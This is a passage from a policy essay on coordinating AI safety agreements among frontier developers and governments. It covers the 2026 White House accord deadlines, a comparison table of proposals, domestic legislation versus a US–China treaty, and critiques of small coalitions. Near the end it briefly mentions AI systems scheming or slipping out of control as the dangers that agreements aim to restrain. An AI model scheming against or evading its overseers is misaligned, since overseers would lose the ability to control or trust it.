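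The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. None of them depends on the other five companies meeting theirs, so the stated terms don't excuse a company for being late because a rival is.

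| Proposal | Who takes part | What starts the restraint | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett (2023) | Frontier developers | A model fails a danger test | Public pressure |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | States | A large training run carries unacceptable risk | Incentives to join |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | A coalition led by the US and China | The agreement itself | Force as a last resort |
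| AI Futures Project | US developers, then China | A US government order | The US can speed up again |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democracies, then China | Company commitments, regulation and later treaties | Restrictions on chips and copying |
| Amodei, November 2026 | US developers by law, alongside talks with China | Legislation, with some voluntary steps first | Export controls continue |
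| White House accord (2026) | Six companies | Their signatures | Nothing specified |

### Legislation can replace some of the signatures

A government can meet part of a threshold without asking any company to join. Suppose A, B and C are American and D and E are Chinese. A US law requiring the practice would cover 75 per cent of frontier computing power on the day it took effect. No American developer could free-ride on the others or delay the start to win concessions. A Chinese law could cover the remaining 25 per cent.

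The participation problem is then mainly between the US and Chinese governments, and a treaty between them needs a threshold of two out of two. If each side would gain from mutual restraint, the threshold protects both from being bound alone. It also lets either government block the treaty for reasons unrelated to AI. A US law that applied only while China had an equivalent law would take effect no sooner than a treaty, but each government could write its own text.

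In September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government was close to such an agreement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that the US–China summit produced no agreement to slow AI development.

### Should a small group start first?

Supporters of an early start argue that a modest agreement can lead to a larger one. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, thezvi calls the accord real but limited progress, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. AI Futures Project expects officials and auditors to learn from early domestic rules how to run stricter ones, including international ones. Starting small also lets members discover problems before the rules apply to everyone. For example, an auditor might find that it can't tell training from other uses of the same chips.

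Amodei describes one way a safety practice could spread without a threshold. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He claims that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The effect would be strongest among companies that compete for the same staff, so it may not reach a Chinese developer. thezvi worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, and that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to build more powerful models faster.

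Critics doubt that a small group can restrain anyone outside it. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) responds to an earlier essay by Amodei, which proposed coordinating rules among democracies and sharing chips with trusted partners. A biological weapon or an uncontrolled AI system would threaten members and non-members alike, so Ryan wants institutions designed to include rivals from the start, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was. He argues that a closed coalition can't inspect the places where much of the risk lies, and that countries are less likely to obey rules they didn't help write.

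Ryan concedes that inspection across rival states is hard. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing verification early. A small agreement now is compatible with that conclusion if its members develop inspection methods that rivals could accept later.

Chinese state media have also complained about legitimacy. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*, which compared the American companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper speaks for a government with its own interest in the matter, but the objection is predictable, because a Chinese developer would be joining an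 agreement after its competitors had chosen the safety practice, measure of size and penalties.

The strength of the critics' case depends on the obligation. Three developers could sensibly start with a rule against scheming, which keeps much of its value even if others don't join. If the agreement required safeguards against misuse or limits on speed, a group with 45 per cent of frontier computing power would bear most of the burden of restraint, and might still do so without reducing the main danger.

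The founders can also make it easier for the agreement to grow. They could admit any developer on the same terms, set the required share low enough that no single company can block the agreement, and let new members propose changes to the practice and to how auditors measure it. Letting new members propose changes would answer part of China's complaint, but it would also give every large newcomer an opportunity to demand weaker rules as a condition of joining.
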